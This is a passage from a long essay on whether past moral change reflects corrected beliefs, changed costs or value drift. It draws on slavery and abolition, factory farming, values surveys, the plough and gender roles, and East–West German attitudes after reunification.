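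Cortisol rises with stress and testosterone is associated with aggression, but neither measures a moral view. A man can be furious at an insult and still think it wrong to hit anyone. The letters are better evidence, although the employers who answered them may not be typical. Some philosophers also think that the employers agreed on whether a killing was wrong, and differed only in how strongly they disapproved of it or how readily they forgave it.

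Doris and Stich doubt that agreement on the facts would remove the difference, since both groups know what an insult is. The groups might still disagree about whether a man who lets an insult pass will suffer worse ones. A southerner may believe that he will, and may be right where everybody shares the code. This belief could explain the southerner's own behaviour, but it explains the letters poorly, because an employer gains no safety by being kind to a stranger from Michigan. The code's persistence matters more for the history of values. The code made sense as protection for herds, but it has remained after most of the herds have gone. On this account, a practical response became something that people valued for itself and taught to their children.

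Other studies tested directly whether people who disagreed morally also disagreed about the facts. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) describes unpublished research in which Chinese and American students read about authorities who framed an innocent man for murder to stop a mob from rioting and killing many people. The Americans tended to call this wrong, while the Chinese students tended to call it right and hold the mob responsible. The two groups largely agreed on whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering. Another study found that rural Maya in Chiapas did not consider harm caused by an action worse than the same harm caused by failing to act, although urban Maya nearby did.

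Fitzpatrick replies that such findings do not rule out eventual agreement. Both groups of students seem to care about individual liberty and public peace, but they differ over how to trade one against the other. Most moral judgements are also quick intuitions that people cannot explain when asked, so they may reveal little about what anyone would think after working to make their judgements and principles consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) concludes that, until philosophers agree on what counts as a shortcoming in moral thinking, it is premature to estimate how much disagreement would remain without such shortcomings.

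This caution supports belief in moral truth more than it supports the view that past moral changes corrected factual beliefs. People who weigh liberty against peace differently have different final values. Ideal reflection may one day remove that difference, but actual societies have done very little of it. The studies therefore give a modest reason not to assume that our ancestors shared our values and merely had worse information.

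### What slaveholders believed

Like defenders of the witch trials, American defenders of slavery made false factual claims. They said that Black people were less intelligent and were better off under a master's care. If slavery depended on these claims, correcting them should have ended it.

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, explain why beliefs in a group's inferiority were hard to correct. People whom the law shuts out of schools and confines to menial work get little chance to display the abilities they are said to lack. Everyday experience then seems to confirm the prejudice that was used to justify shutting them out. Some of the injustice may have to end before most people can see that the belief was false. If so, the correction is more likely to follow the reform than to cause it. Consistent with this, belief in Black inferiority remained common among white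 Americans for generations after slavery was abolished in 1865.

Better evidence did little to change arguments for slavery, even when it was available. According to the 1840 US census, insanity and what officials called idiocy were nearly ten times as common among Black people in the free states as in the slave states. John C. Calhoun, then Secretary of State, cited the figures in 1844 as proof that freedom harmed Black people. Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts physician, had already found that the census recorded insane Black residents in towns where no Black people lived. The government stood by its figures, and defenders of slavery continued to quote them.

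Some slaveholders kept slaves without relying on the belief that Black people were inferior. Thomas Jefferson had suggested in the 1780s that Black people were inferior in reason, but in 1809 he told a French critic that he hoped to see his doubts about their ability refuted, and that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton's superior mind had not made him the lord of other people. Jefferson saw that inferior reason would not justify slavery, yet he still owned slaves when he died in 1826.

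Buchanan and Powell use an example from Alexis de Tocqueville to show a moral failure that no fact would have corrected. Before the Revolution, an affectionate French grandmother wrote to her daughter and mentioned in passing that the authorities had tortured to death the leader of a tax protest and hanged others from the village by her family's estate. She thought this would teach people to respect their governors and not throw stones in their gardens. She knew what had happened to her neighbours, but she hardly cared. If many slaveholders were like her, they needed to care more about the people they enslaved, rather than learn more facts.

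### Why slavery ended

According to economic explanations of abolition, people gave up slavery when it became unprofitable. Eric Williams (1944), in *Capitalism and Slavery*, argued that Britain turned against slavery once the West Indian colonies were in decline and manufacturers wanted free trade. Seymour Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that the slave colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and that abolition helped to ruin them. Emancipation was also expensive. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million, about two fifths of a year's government spending, to compensate slave owners for some 800,000 people, but gave those people nothing.

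Costs explain more of abolition in the northern United States. Where the growing season is short, it is cheaper for a farmer to hire hands for the harvest than to feed a slave through the winter. The North had relatively few slaves, and its lawmakers limited the losses to their owners. Pennsylvania's act of 1780 freed only children born afterwards, and only once they had served their mothers' masters until the age of 28. But climate cannot fully explain abolition, because Mexico and Britain's Caribbean colonies, where crops grow all year, also abolished slavery decades before the American South.

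More fundamentally, the economic explanation doesn't account for why slavery was abolished by law. An unprofitable practice can lapse without a ban, as hand spinning did. People ban a practice when others still want to continue it, so the abolition acts are evidence that some people wanted slavery to end for reasons other than poor returns from their own slaves. Those reasons could still have been selfish, since northern manufacturers in the United States had grounds to resent the political power of the slave states, but the Quakers and evangelicals who led the British campaign had much less to gain.

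It is harder to say whether the campaigners had new values or drew new conclusions from old ones. Their most famous image, from 1787, showed a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" The question appeals to values its audience already professed. A Christian who realised that his duty to love his neighbour covered the man in chains had reasoned from his existing values, which isn't drift by the definition used here. Someone who joined because the picture moved her and her friends had joined may well have drifted. The petitions don't show which kind of supporter signed them.

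Enslaved people had always known that slavery was bad for them, but their ability to make other people act on this changed. The revolution that began in Haiti in 1791 ended slavery there by force. Buchanan and Powell contrast the American Civil War, in which some 700,000 combatants died, with a British abolition that they describe as bloodless. That description leaves out the rising of tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans at Christmas 1831, after which the authorities executed more than 300 people. Parliament passed its abolition act less than two years later. The rising made slavery more expensive to defend and also changed British opinion, so it worked through both costs and values. Abolition needed many causes at once, which supports the philosopher William MacAskill's view that it was far from inevitable.

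### The cotton gin

The cotton gin strengthened American slavery, which shows that better knowledge and tools do not reliably undermine bad practices. In the 1780s slavery had some prospect of weakening, because tobacco was wearing out the soil of Virginia and Maryland. Short-fibred cotton could grow across much of the South, but its seeds clung so tightly that a worker needed about a day to clean a pound by hand. Whitney's gin pulled the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds and cleaned some fifty pounds a day. Planters could then sell as much cotton as their enslaved workers could pick, and no machine picked it for well over a century.

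The first US census, in 1790, counted about 698,000 enslaved people. The later counts show how the number grew, and where.

| Census | United States | Mississippi | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 894,000 | 3,500 | 106,000 |
| 1830 | 2,009,000 | 66,000 | 103,000 |
| 1860 | 3,954,000 | 437,000 | 87,000 |

The growth of the national enslaved population is, alone, weak evidence of the cotton gin's effect. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808, and most of the later growth came from births, some of which would have happened without cotton. Differences between states are better evidence. The enslaved population rose more than a hundredfold in Mississippi, which grew a great deal of cotton, and fell in Maryland, which grew almost none. Owners and traders moved roughly a million people from the older states to the new cotton lands. Demand from British mills mattered as much as the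 gin, but the mills also depended on new machinery.

None of this requires a change in anyone's values. Suppose a planter dislikes owning people enough to give up 5 units of profit to avoid it, and slave labour on exhausted tobacco land earns him 4 more than hired labour would. He therefore hires workers. If the cotton gin raises that advantage to 9, he buys slaves, even though he dislikes owning them as much as before. The gin has made him better off by his own values. The optimists' argument doesn't rule this out, because it covers only practices that fail the people who maintain them.

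Attitudes later changed for the worse. Many southern leaders of Jefferson's generation had called slavery an evil that they did not know how to end, but in 1837 Calhoun told the Senate that it was "a positive good". The planter in the example would be more comfortable if he came to agree with Calhoun, because he would keep the 9 and lose the 5. The profits from slavery plausibly made this belief attractive to slaveholders, who then found it easier to defend those profits.

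### Cheap chicken

Factory farming is a more recent case in which technology enlarged a practice that many moral standards condemn. Farmers slaughtered about 6.6 billion chickens worldwide in 1961, or about two per person, and now slaughter around 75 billion a year, or about nine per person. Breeders also made the birds grow faster. *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005* (Zuidhof, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) reports that, on the same feed, the 1957 strain averaged 0.9 kilograms at eight weeks and the 2005 strain averaged 4.2 kilograms. Birds that grow this fast often have leg and heart problems.

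The simplest explanation is that people already liked the taste of chicken in 1961, and it has since become much cheaper. People today need not care less about animals than their grandparents did, and some care more. The comparison also limits what Brandt's evidence can show, because people's attitudes to suffering they watch are a poor guide to how much suffering they will pay for. An American who was shocked by the Hopi children's treatment of a few birds might have eaten chicken that night without thinking about how it had lived.

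Optimists can say that factory farming survives because of ignorance, since most customers have never seen inside a broiler shed. Some would certainly buy differently if they had. But customers also have a reason not to look, and there is some evidence that eating meat changes what they believe. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status and mind to meat animals*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave people either dried beef or nuts and then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten the beef expressed less moral concern for animals and rated a cow's moral status lower.

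### Experiments on beliefs and moral views

Historical records seldom reveal whether a belief supported a moral view or followed from it. Experimenters can change one and watch the other.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, corrected a belief about other people's opinions. They brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about 30, at a time when few Saudi women worked outside the home. Privately, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to do so, but on average the men guessed that only 63 per cent of the others in the room did. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

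| Outcome | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signed his wife up | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home, 3–5 months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had had an interview | 1% | 6% |
| Wife had a job outside the home | 7% | 9% |

The last difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the later figures cover only the roughly three quarters of the men whom the researchers reached again. Still, one true sentence had a large effect on what people did. It did not need to change what they thought was right, because most of them already approved of women working. The researchers asked for the men's own views before informing them, so the results concern behaviour, not moral attitudes. The men learned that acting on their views would bring less disapproval than they had feared. Mackie's explanation of how footbinding ended relies on the same kind of discovery.

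Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, tested whether moral judgments influence factual beliefs, rather than the reverse. They asked people about invented dilemmas, such as killing one person to save several, and about real disputes such as capital punishment. The more inherently wrong people thought an act was, the more harm and the less good they expected it to do. These correlations didn't show which influenced the other, so in a third study people read an essay arguing that capital punishment was inherently right or inherently wrong. The essays contained no information about its effects, but readers changed their beliefs about its harms and benefits to fit the essay's position.

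An essay on one issue is a weaker influence than a lifetime of profit from cotton, and we don't know from the third study how long the new beliefs lasted. But the study does establish that moral views can influence factual beliefs. Liu and Ditto also found that beliefs and moral views matched most closely among people who thought they knew the subject well. This counts somewhat against the hope that education will make people base their values on the facts, although people can feel well informed without being so.

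The two experiments help explain why corrections sometimes work at once and sometimes fail for decades. The men in Riyadh already wanted to do what the new information allowed, whereas Calhoun disliked what Jarvis's corrections implied and had the power to ignore them.

### Separating the three explanations

The cases differ in which explanation fits best, and in what further evidence could change the verdict.

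| Case | Best fit | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| End of witch trials | Corrected beliefs, first about confessions and later about witches | Judges who trusted confessions made under torture but refused to use them |
| Gradual abolition in the northern US | Lower costs, which let existing scruples win | Equally early abolition where slaves were many and profitable |
| British abolition | Wider concern, helped by rebellion | Support mainly from people who stood to gain |
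| Spread of American slavery after 1794 | Changed costs, with beliefs following | Claims that slavery was good spreading before cotton paid |
| Southern honour | A value that outlived its original use | Disappearance among southerners who move to safe northern towns |
| Growth of factory farming | Changed costs | Buyers who stay with caged birds when the alternative is as cheap |
| Women's job applications in Riyadh | Corrected beliefs about other people | A rise in private approval large enough to explain the applications |

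Wills could be especially useful evidence on slavery, because an owner who frees his slaves at his death gives up nothing he could have enjoyed himself, though his heirs lose a good deal. Virginia made it easy to free slaves in 1782, and George Washington did so by will in 1799. If owners freed fewer people whenever slave prices rose and more whenever prices fell, their decisions depended mostly on cost. If such wills became rarer in Calhoun's time even in years when prices were low, and even among owners without children to provide for, the owners' values had probably changed as well.

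The same comparison is possible today for factory farming, because people both vote on it and buy its products. In 2018 about 63 per cent of California's voters backed a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, when most American hens still lived in cages. A single vote almost never decides the result, so a voter can express concern for hens at practically no cost, while a shopper pays for it every week. The gap between the two choices gives a rough idea of how much of the practice depends on price. It doesn't measure how much voters would pay if the decision were theirs alone, and some of them may have expected the ban to cost them nothing.

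## What surveys and natural experiments show about values under new conditions

Votes on hens and purchases of eggs concern one practice in one place. To find out whether values in general change with people's circumstances, social scientists have asked people in many countries the same questions over several decades. They also look for natural experiments, in which an outside event changed one group's conditions but not those of a similar group.

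### Security and self-expression

Ronald Inglehart, an American political scientist, argued from the 1970s onwards that prosperity changes people's priorities. In his version of modernisation theory, people care most about whatever is in short supply, so hungry or frightened people put food and safety first. He also argued that priorities mostly form while people are growing up and change little afterwards, so a country's values should lag behind its living standards by a generation or so.

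Inglehart asked Western Europeans which two of four goals mattered most for their country: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, or protecting free speech. He called people who chose order and prices materialists, and those who chose a say in government and free speech postmaterialists. In 1970 there were about four materialists for every postmaterialist. The ratio was more than ten to one among the oldest people, but the groups were nearly equal among the youngest adults. The younger generations did not become more materialist over the following decades, as they would have if ageing explained the difference. By about 2000 there were roughly as many postmaterialists as materialists.

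The claim about scarcity is compatible with the optimists' premise that final values stay the same. Two people who value bread and free speech in the same way may still choose differently between them if one has a single loaf and the other has a full larder. The claim about youth is harder to reconcile with that premise. If two women now live in equal comfort, and one still puts order first because she grew up in wartime, they seem to want different things. However, part of the difference could lie in their beliefs, since the woman who grew up in wartime may know better what disorder is like.

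The results also depend on wording. The list of goals mentions prices but not jobs. The political scientist Harold Clarke and his colleagues pointed out that when inflation fell and unemployment rose in the early 1980s, people worried about work had no matching goal to choose. Some picked "more say in government" and so looked like postmaterialists. When they replaced prices with jobs in surveys in Canada and Germany, the balance between materialists and postmaterialists changed markedly.

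The World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has since covered more than a hundred countries, asks people how far divorce, abortion or homosexuality can be justified, which qualities children should learn at home, and whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Christian Welzel, who developed the theory with Inglehart, combines twelve such questions into an index of "emancipative values", which put a person's freedom to choose above obedience to the group. He argues that wealth and schooling give people the means to run their own lives, that people then come to value the freedom to do so, and that in time they demand democracy. Richer countries do tend to score higher on the index.

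### Countries moving apart

A study published in 2024 found that countries have become less alike in their values. We might expect the opposite if wealth moves every country towards self-expression, since most countries have become richer. The researchers used forty questions that the survey had asked in all seven of its rounds, from 1981 to 2022, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. For each question, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread tended to grow over time on 27 of the forty questions.

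Disagreement between countries grew most on questions about personal freedom. Between the first round and the last, it rose by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Most countries did not move in opposite directions like this. On the questions that divided countries most, average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive, while those in Africa and Asia stayed about the same.

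A modernisation theorist can reply that countries may be on the same path at different times. Suppose approval of divorce rises from 20 to 80 per cent in two countries, at one point a year, but starts rising thirty years later in one than in the other. The gap between them grows to 30 points over thirty years, stays there for another thirty, and then closes. A survey that covered only the first forty years would find divergence followed by a plateau. The study did find that divergence slowed among the 33 countries with data for each of the last three decades. Their values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s.

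Canada and Hong Kong are a harder test, because each had an income per person of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average view of whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Current income can't explain the widening gap. Income in childhood might explain part of it, since in 1960 people in Hong Kong earned only about a fifth as much as Canadians, and many who were children then are still alive. If so, Hong Kong should catch up as that generation dies. If Hong Kong's younger generations also level off well below Canada's, the idea of a single path will look much weaker. In the full study, richer European countries had more unusual values, but the researchers found no such link in Asia or Africa.

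Hanson discusses the study in a post called *World Value Drift*. The researchers found that countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the period, and that neighbouring countries became more alike even as the world as a whole became less so. The association between nearness and similar values roughly doubled, from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last. This counts against the idea that each country's values drift randomly and independently, which would also make countries diverge but would not produce this pattern. It does not rule out moral fashions that spread through a whole region, which would also make neighbours alike.

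That last comparison covered 11 countries in the first round and 52 in the last, so some of the change could come from which countries took part. The divergence itself remained after several checks for this. The World Values Survey has recruited researchers for an eighth round, planned for 2024 to 2026, which should help show whether the plateau lasts.

### Ancestral ploughs and women's work

Surveys alone cannot establish that conditions change values, because the cause may run the other way. A country may become rich because it lets women work, for example. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, looked for a cause old enough to avoid this problem. They tested the economist Ester Boserup's 1970 suggestion that the plough had made societies less equal. Pulling a plough, or controlling the animal that pulls it, takes a strong grip and upper body. It is also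 hard to combine with looking after small children, and ploughed fields need less of the weeding that women and children usually did. Men therefore worked in the fields and women at home, and people came to believe that this was natural. Where farmers used hoes and digging sticks, women did more of the farming.

The economists matched 7,612 present-day language groups with anthropologists' records of how their ancestors farmed, to estimate the share of people in each country or district whose ancestors used the plough. They then compared places with similar incomes and, as far as they could tell, otherwise similar histories. The table gives the estimated difference between a population whose ancestors all used the plough and one whose ancestors did not use it at all.

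| Outcome | What they compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the labour force | Countries | 12 points lower |
| Firms with a woman among the main owners | Countries | 15 points lower |
| Parliamentary seats held by women | Countries | 5 points lower |
| People who say men have more right to scarce jobs | Districts on the same continent | 19 points higher |
| People who say men have more right to scarce jobs | Districts in the same country | 10 points higher |
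| Women in the labour force | Districts in the same country | No clear difference |
| Women in the labour force | Ethnic groups in the same district, in eight countries | 4 points lower |

The effect is smaller and less certain within countries, where laws and markets are the same for everyone. The 10-point difference in attitudes is only borderline statistically significant. The survey shows no difference in women's work, possibly because it records where people live and not their ethnic group. The census data behind the last row do record ethnic group.

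Perhaps societies that already favoured men were quicker to adopt the plough. To test this, Alesina and colleagues relied on the fact that ploughs help more with some crops than with others. Wheat, barley and rye need a lot of land prepared quickly, whereas sorghum and millet can grow on thin or sloping soils where ploughing is difficult. Soil and climate, which don't depend on people's views about women, therefore partly determined which societies adopted the plough. Estimates based on crop suitability agreed with the other estimates. They would be misleading if land suited to wheat also affected women's lives in some other way, such as by making people richer, although the economists allowed for several such differences.

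The best evidence that the plough affected values, and not only laws and markets, comes from the children of immigrants. People born in the same American or European country face similar laws and employers, whatever their parents' origins. Those with plough-using ancestors were still less supportive of equality for women, and the women among them were less likely to work.

This persistence is compatible with rapid change. Most Americans have ancestors with a long history of ploughing, yet the share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25 to 46 per cent between 1950 and 1970. Ancestral plough use was linked to women's work about as strongly in the 1950s and 1960s as it is now. It therefore helps predict how a country compares with others at a given time, but is much less useful for predicting how its people will live in fifty years. It also explains only about 6 per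 cent of the variation between countries in the share of women who work.

It is less clear whether these attitudes are final values. One of the questions, whether men make better political leaders, is largely factual. A person who says that men have more right to scarce jobs may believe that men have families to support, and might change her answer if she learned otherwise. The economists treat such views as rules of thumb, which save people the effort of working out what is best in each case. But a rule about ploughing is no use to a daughter of immigrants who grows up in Chicago. If she still follows it, either she has not noticed that it no longer applies, or she has come to value it for itself, as southerners seem to have done with honour.

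Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, propose a general theory of such mismatches. When people migrate or their economy changes, their inherited traits no longer fit their situation. Parents then adapt what they teach, people copy their neighbours, and groups with better-fitting traits grow faster. The theory implies that old values persist for a time after conditions change, but not forever. The economists found support for some of its predictions in folk tales, music and surveys of attitudes, but this evidence concerns differences between groups and gives little indication of how long the lag usually lasts.

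### East and West Germans after reunification

Germany offers a better measure of how fast values change. From 1945 to 1990 it was divided along a line set by Allied troop positions and agreements, not by what Germans wanted. East Germans lived under communism, then almost overnight got the laws and economy of the West. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) asked whether communism had changed what East Germans wanted from government. They used an annual survey of the same households. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said whether the state or private forces should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people in need of care.

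In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to say that the state should be mainly responsible for people's financial security. By 2002 the gap had narrowed by about 4 to 6 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at that rate it would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years. They attributed about a third of the narrowing to older people dying and younger ones coming of age, and two thirds to people changing their minds.

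A later analysis added answers from 2017, by which time the gaps had almost stopped narrowing. At the new rate, the gap over support for the unemployed would still have closed by 2025, but the gap over support for the sick would take another 98 years to close, and the gap over support for people in need of care another 208. The exact figures are unreliable, since the first forecast extended a trend in the same way and was wrong. But they show how quickly people can begin to adjust to a new system and then stop. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, East and West did not move significantly closer after 2002. Their gap over support for the unemployed, for instance, shrank by 0.5 points in those 15 years, compared with 6.8 points in the full sample, which some people had joined and others had left.

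West Germans meanwhile became more favourable to the state, so the two groups did not simply converge on the old western view. We might expect that convergence if easterners had been mistaken and had learned better.

Some easterners may have had different views before 1945, and about three million people, probably including many who disliked state control, left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. But neither would easily explain why older easterners, who had lived under communism longest, favoured the state more than younger ones did, while in the West older people favoured it less. A more serious problem is that nobody asked the question until 1997, when easterners had also been through seven years of factory closures and job losses. Allowing for unemployment in each German state reduces the estimated effect of having lived in the East by roughly a quarter to a third.

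Part of the remaining gap between eastern and western Germans is a difference in beliefs. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that easterners were more likely to think that social conditions decide how a person's life turns out. Someone who believes this may care about the unemployed as much as a westerner who thinks most of them could find work, but be more likely to support state help for them. The economists also found signs that people favour state help because they are used to it, which is closer to a change in values.

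Parents seem to have passed the difference on to their children. Among 867 young people born in the 1990s, after the Wall fell, those with a parent from the East favoured a larger role for the state on all five questions. The difference was clearly statistically significant only on the question about families, and borderline on the one about the old. Being born in the East made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for the parents' origin. The sample is small, so the result is fragile, but it matches what Alesina and colleagues found among the children of immigrants.

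### Changed minds and new generations

A country's average opinion can change because people change their minds or because different people are alive to answer. Suppose 40 per cent of adults approve of something in 2000 and 54 per cent in 2020. In between, a quarter of the adults died, of whom 16 per cent approved, and an equal number of young people took their place, of whom 60 per cent approve. Replacement then accounts for

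0.25 × (60 − 16) = 11 points

The other three quarters of the population lived through the whole period, and their approval rose from 48 to 52 per cent. That accounts for

0.75 × (52 − 48) = 3 points

Together these account for the 14-point rise. Researchers can make this kind of estimate from surveys that draw a new sample each time, such as the World Values Survey, by tracking groups of people born in the same years. These surveys can't show whether a particular person changed her mind, because each person answers only once.

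Even two interviews are not enough to show that someone's view has changed for good. A woman who answers 2 on a five-point scale in one interview and 4 in the next may have changed her view, or her view may have been about 3 all along and her answers varied with her mood or her reading of the question. A third interview helps to separate these explanations. Her third answer should be near 4 if her view changed for good, and near 3 if it never changed, because then her first answer is as good a guide as her second.

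*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) applied this reasoning to 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of Americans three times each, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed, but settled views explained them somewhat better than lasting changes of mind did. Most of the change was short-lived or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues. A later test on more than 500 questions from the same survey found stronger evidence that people's views settle before adulthood.

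Four years is a short time to look for changes in people's views. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that findings from short panels conflict with growing evidence that people change after major transitions in their lives, and uses six long-running panels to reconcile the two. Its model allows for both lasting effects of early experiences and later change. The German results suggest a similar combination, since many adults changed their minds soon after a drastic change of system and few did later. A view may therefore be stable because little has happened to disturb it.

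If a society's values change mainly because younger generations replace older ones, the change may be drift rather than learning. An adult who changes her mind has usually heard some reason for doing so, good or bad, but a child who grows up in a rich and peaceful country may come to value self-expression without ever considering the alternative. If a society's values change in this second way, they have drifted. Replacement doesn't prove drift, however, because young people also hear arguments, and they may judge them more fairly because they have less invested in the old view.

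### Energy and the values of whole ages

The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris extends the idea that values follow conditions to all of human history. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), he recalls that when he was a student in Greece in 1982, he met an old farmer riding a donkey while his wife walked behind with a heavy sack. When asked why she wasn't riding, the farmer said she had no donkey. Morris thinks the man held values that suited people who lived by farming, and was neither wicked nor stupid.

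Morris divides history by how people obtain energy, including food and fuel. Foragers capture roughly 5,000 kilocalories per person a day, farmers between 10,000 and 30,000, and modern Americans about 230,000. He argues that each source of energy works best with a certain kind of society, and that societies whose values fit their energy source do better. Foragers move around, store little and need to share, so anyone who tries to dominate the others gets little support. Farming societies are large and need rulers to keep order and organise work. Industrial economies need mobile workers, free markets and peace.

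| Attitude to | Foragers | Farmers | Users of fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political inequality | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Inequality of wealth | Bad | Good | Tolerable |
| Inequality between men and women | Tolerable | Good | Bad |
| Violence | Tolerable | Less tolerable | Bad |

These are broad generalisations with many exceptions, and the evidence on foragers comes largely from the few groups that survived long enough for anthropologists to visit. They also leave out differences among farmers. The plough study shows that people who farmed with hoes treated women differently from people who farmed with ploughs, although Morris would call both farmers. Classical Athens lived mostly on grain and olives but gave its male citizens an equal vote, though it excluded women and depended on slaves.

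The book includes replies from several critics. The classicist Richard Seaford suspects that a theory in which energy determines everything partly reflects the commercial values of its own age. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes the values people hold from those they ought to hold. She doubts that people could see their own values as Morris does. A peasant who obeys his lord because he thinks it right would lose that reason if he concluded that he believed it only because farming societies need lords. She also suggests that people may have a natural tendency to find real moral values, which social pressures can distort. If so, the farmers' approval of inequality might be a distortion, and modern values might be a partial recovery from it. Morris's evidence can't show which account is right, since farmers would have approved of inequality under either one.

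Sauer also counts energy capture among the causes of moral improvement. He argues that as societies grow, they let more people share in the benefits of cooperation on fairer terms. Morris's farming societies are a problem for this view, because they were far larger than foraging bands but much less equal. Sauer could answer that they at least gave strangers some protection, but a society can extend its concern to more people without treating them more equally.

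If Morris is even roughly right, values do not change at random, but his theory doesn't imply that present values will last. In his table, approval of political inequality rises with farming and falls again with fossil fuels, and nothing in the theory prevents another reversal if the source of energy changes again. Smaller reversals can apparently happen when people become less secure, as Inglehart's theory implies. He and Wayne Baker reported in 2000 that Russia and several other former Soviet republics had moved away from self-expression as their economies collapsed in the 1990s.

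### Rerunning history

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill uses a thought experiment to explore how far conditions determine values. He imagines history rerun a hundred times, reaching today's level of technology each time, and asks in how many of those worlds more than 1 per cent of people would still be slaves. He thinks the number is more likely than not to be between 10 and 90. The range is wide because he thinks abolition depended heavily on particular campaigns that might never have succeeded.

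A critic who had studied under Welzel objected that MacAskill's discussion of contingency ignored decades of research on modernisation. If societies with very different starting points adopt similar values as they become richer and better educated, most of the hundred worlds should come to value personal freedom, and far fewer should keep slaves. The critic also had doubts about this objection, because researchers explained the spread of postmaterialist values after it had begun and might not have predicted it in 1940. The critic added that even if the general direction of change is predictable, the particular values that matter most may not be.

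The evidence from existing countries is also weak here because they share one history, in which rich and powerful countries opposed to slavery put pressure on the others. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery only in 1962, partly because of such pressure. Seventy-six countries that trade with one another and watch each other's films can't be treated as independent cases. Welzel himself reports that cultural zones account for about 70 per cent of the variation between countries in how democratic they are, and that this has hardly changed in 120 years, which suggests that a region's past still matters after it becomes rich.

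Industry and schooling have not always prevented forced labour either. Germany was one of the most industrialised and best-educated countries in the world, yet by the summer of 1944 more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working there, most of them under compulsion. The system lasted only a few years and ended because Germany lost the war, so we don't know whether peace and prosperity would have undermined it.

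The answer also depends on what the experiment holds fixed. Slavery would be rare in the reruns if today's technology requires a large educated workforce and education makes people value freedom, but it might be common if a small educated class could run the same machines. The definition of slavery also matters. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that about 50 million people, or roughly 0.6 per cent of humanity, were in forced labour or forced marriage in 2021, so by a broad definition our world is not far below MacAskill's threshold.

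Suppose a reader gives a 60 per cent probability to the modernisation account, on which 5 of the hundred worlds would keep slavery, and 40 per cent to an account on which 50 would. The number she should expect is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 50 = 23

She would no longer share MacAskill's confidence that the number is between 10 and 90, because she thinks 5 is more likely. But she should still expect nearly a quarter of the worlds to have both present-day technology and slavery.

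## Whether people inside history can tell progress from drift

In each of MacAskill's hundred worlds, including the ones with slavery, most people would probably think their values were better than their ancestors'. People judge the past by their current values, which are themselves a product of that past, so they would see improvement whether their ancestors had been learning or drifting.

### Judging the past by the present

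The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Has Civilization Made Moral Progress?*, describes what he calls the Local Pinnacle Illusion. He imagines three cultures that share some values and differ on others. Members of the first culture think the second is wrong about one thing and the third about another, so they conclude that their own is best. Members of the other two reason the same way. If the first culture is the most recent, its members call the differences progress, though a visitor from the past might call them decadence and complain about divorce, moneylending and the neglect of religion.

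The news site Vox asked 15 experts which present practices people would find unthinkable in fifty years. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why Moral Progress Is Not Inevitable*, all but one assumed that history would move towards their own views. An expert with good arguments has some reason to expect them to win, but a bishop in 1500 who was sure of his arguments against heresy could also have predicted that his views would win.

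Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, answers the charge of circularity by defining progress as change that a person endorses for a good reason, such as better knowledge or reasoning, rather than as whatever comes later. He expects most readers to see the growing acceptance of homosexuality as an example. This definition makes the word clearer, but readers still judge changes by values they got from their own time. Their reasons would count for more if they could have persuaded people who did not yet hold the conclusion. A change brought about by such persuasion would be reasoned from earlier values, and so would not be drift.

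Defenders of progress also point out that chemists judge old chemistry by present standards, and nobody objects. In *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, Hanson compares moral change with progress in statistics. When statistics improves a discussion, we can usually name the test used and trace it back to the people who taught and developed it. It is much harder to name the discovery that led people to accept divorce, or to show that it caused the change.

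The philosopher Michael Huemer believes in both moral truth and moral progress, but he accepts part of the objection. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, he says that people cannot use moral beliefs they got from their culture to show that the culture is a good guide to morality. He looks instead at the pattern of change over centuries.

### How a random walk looks from its end

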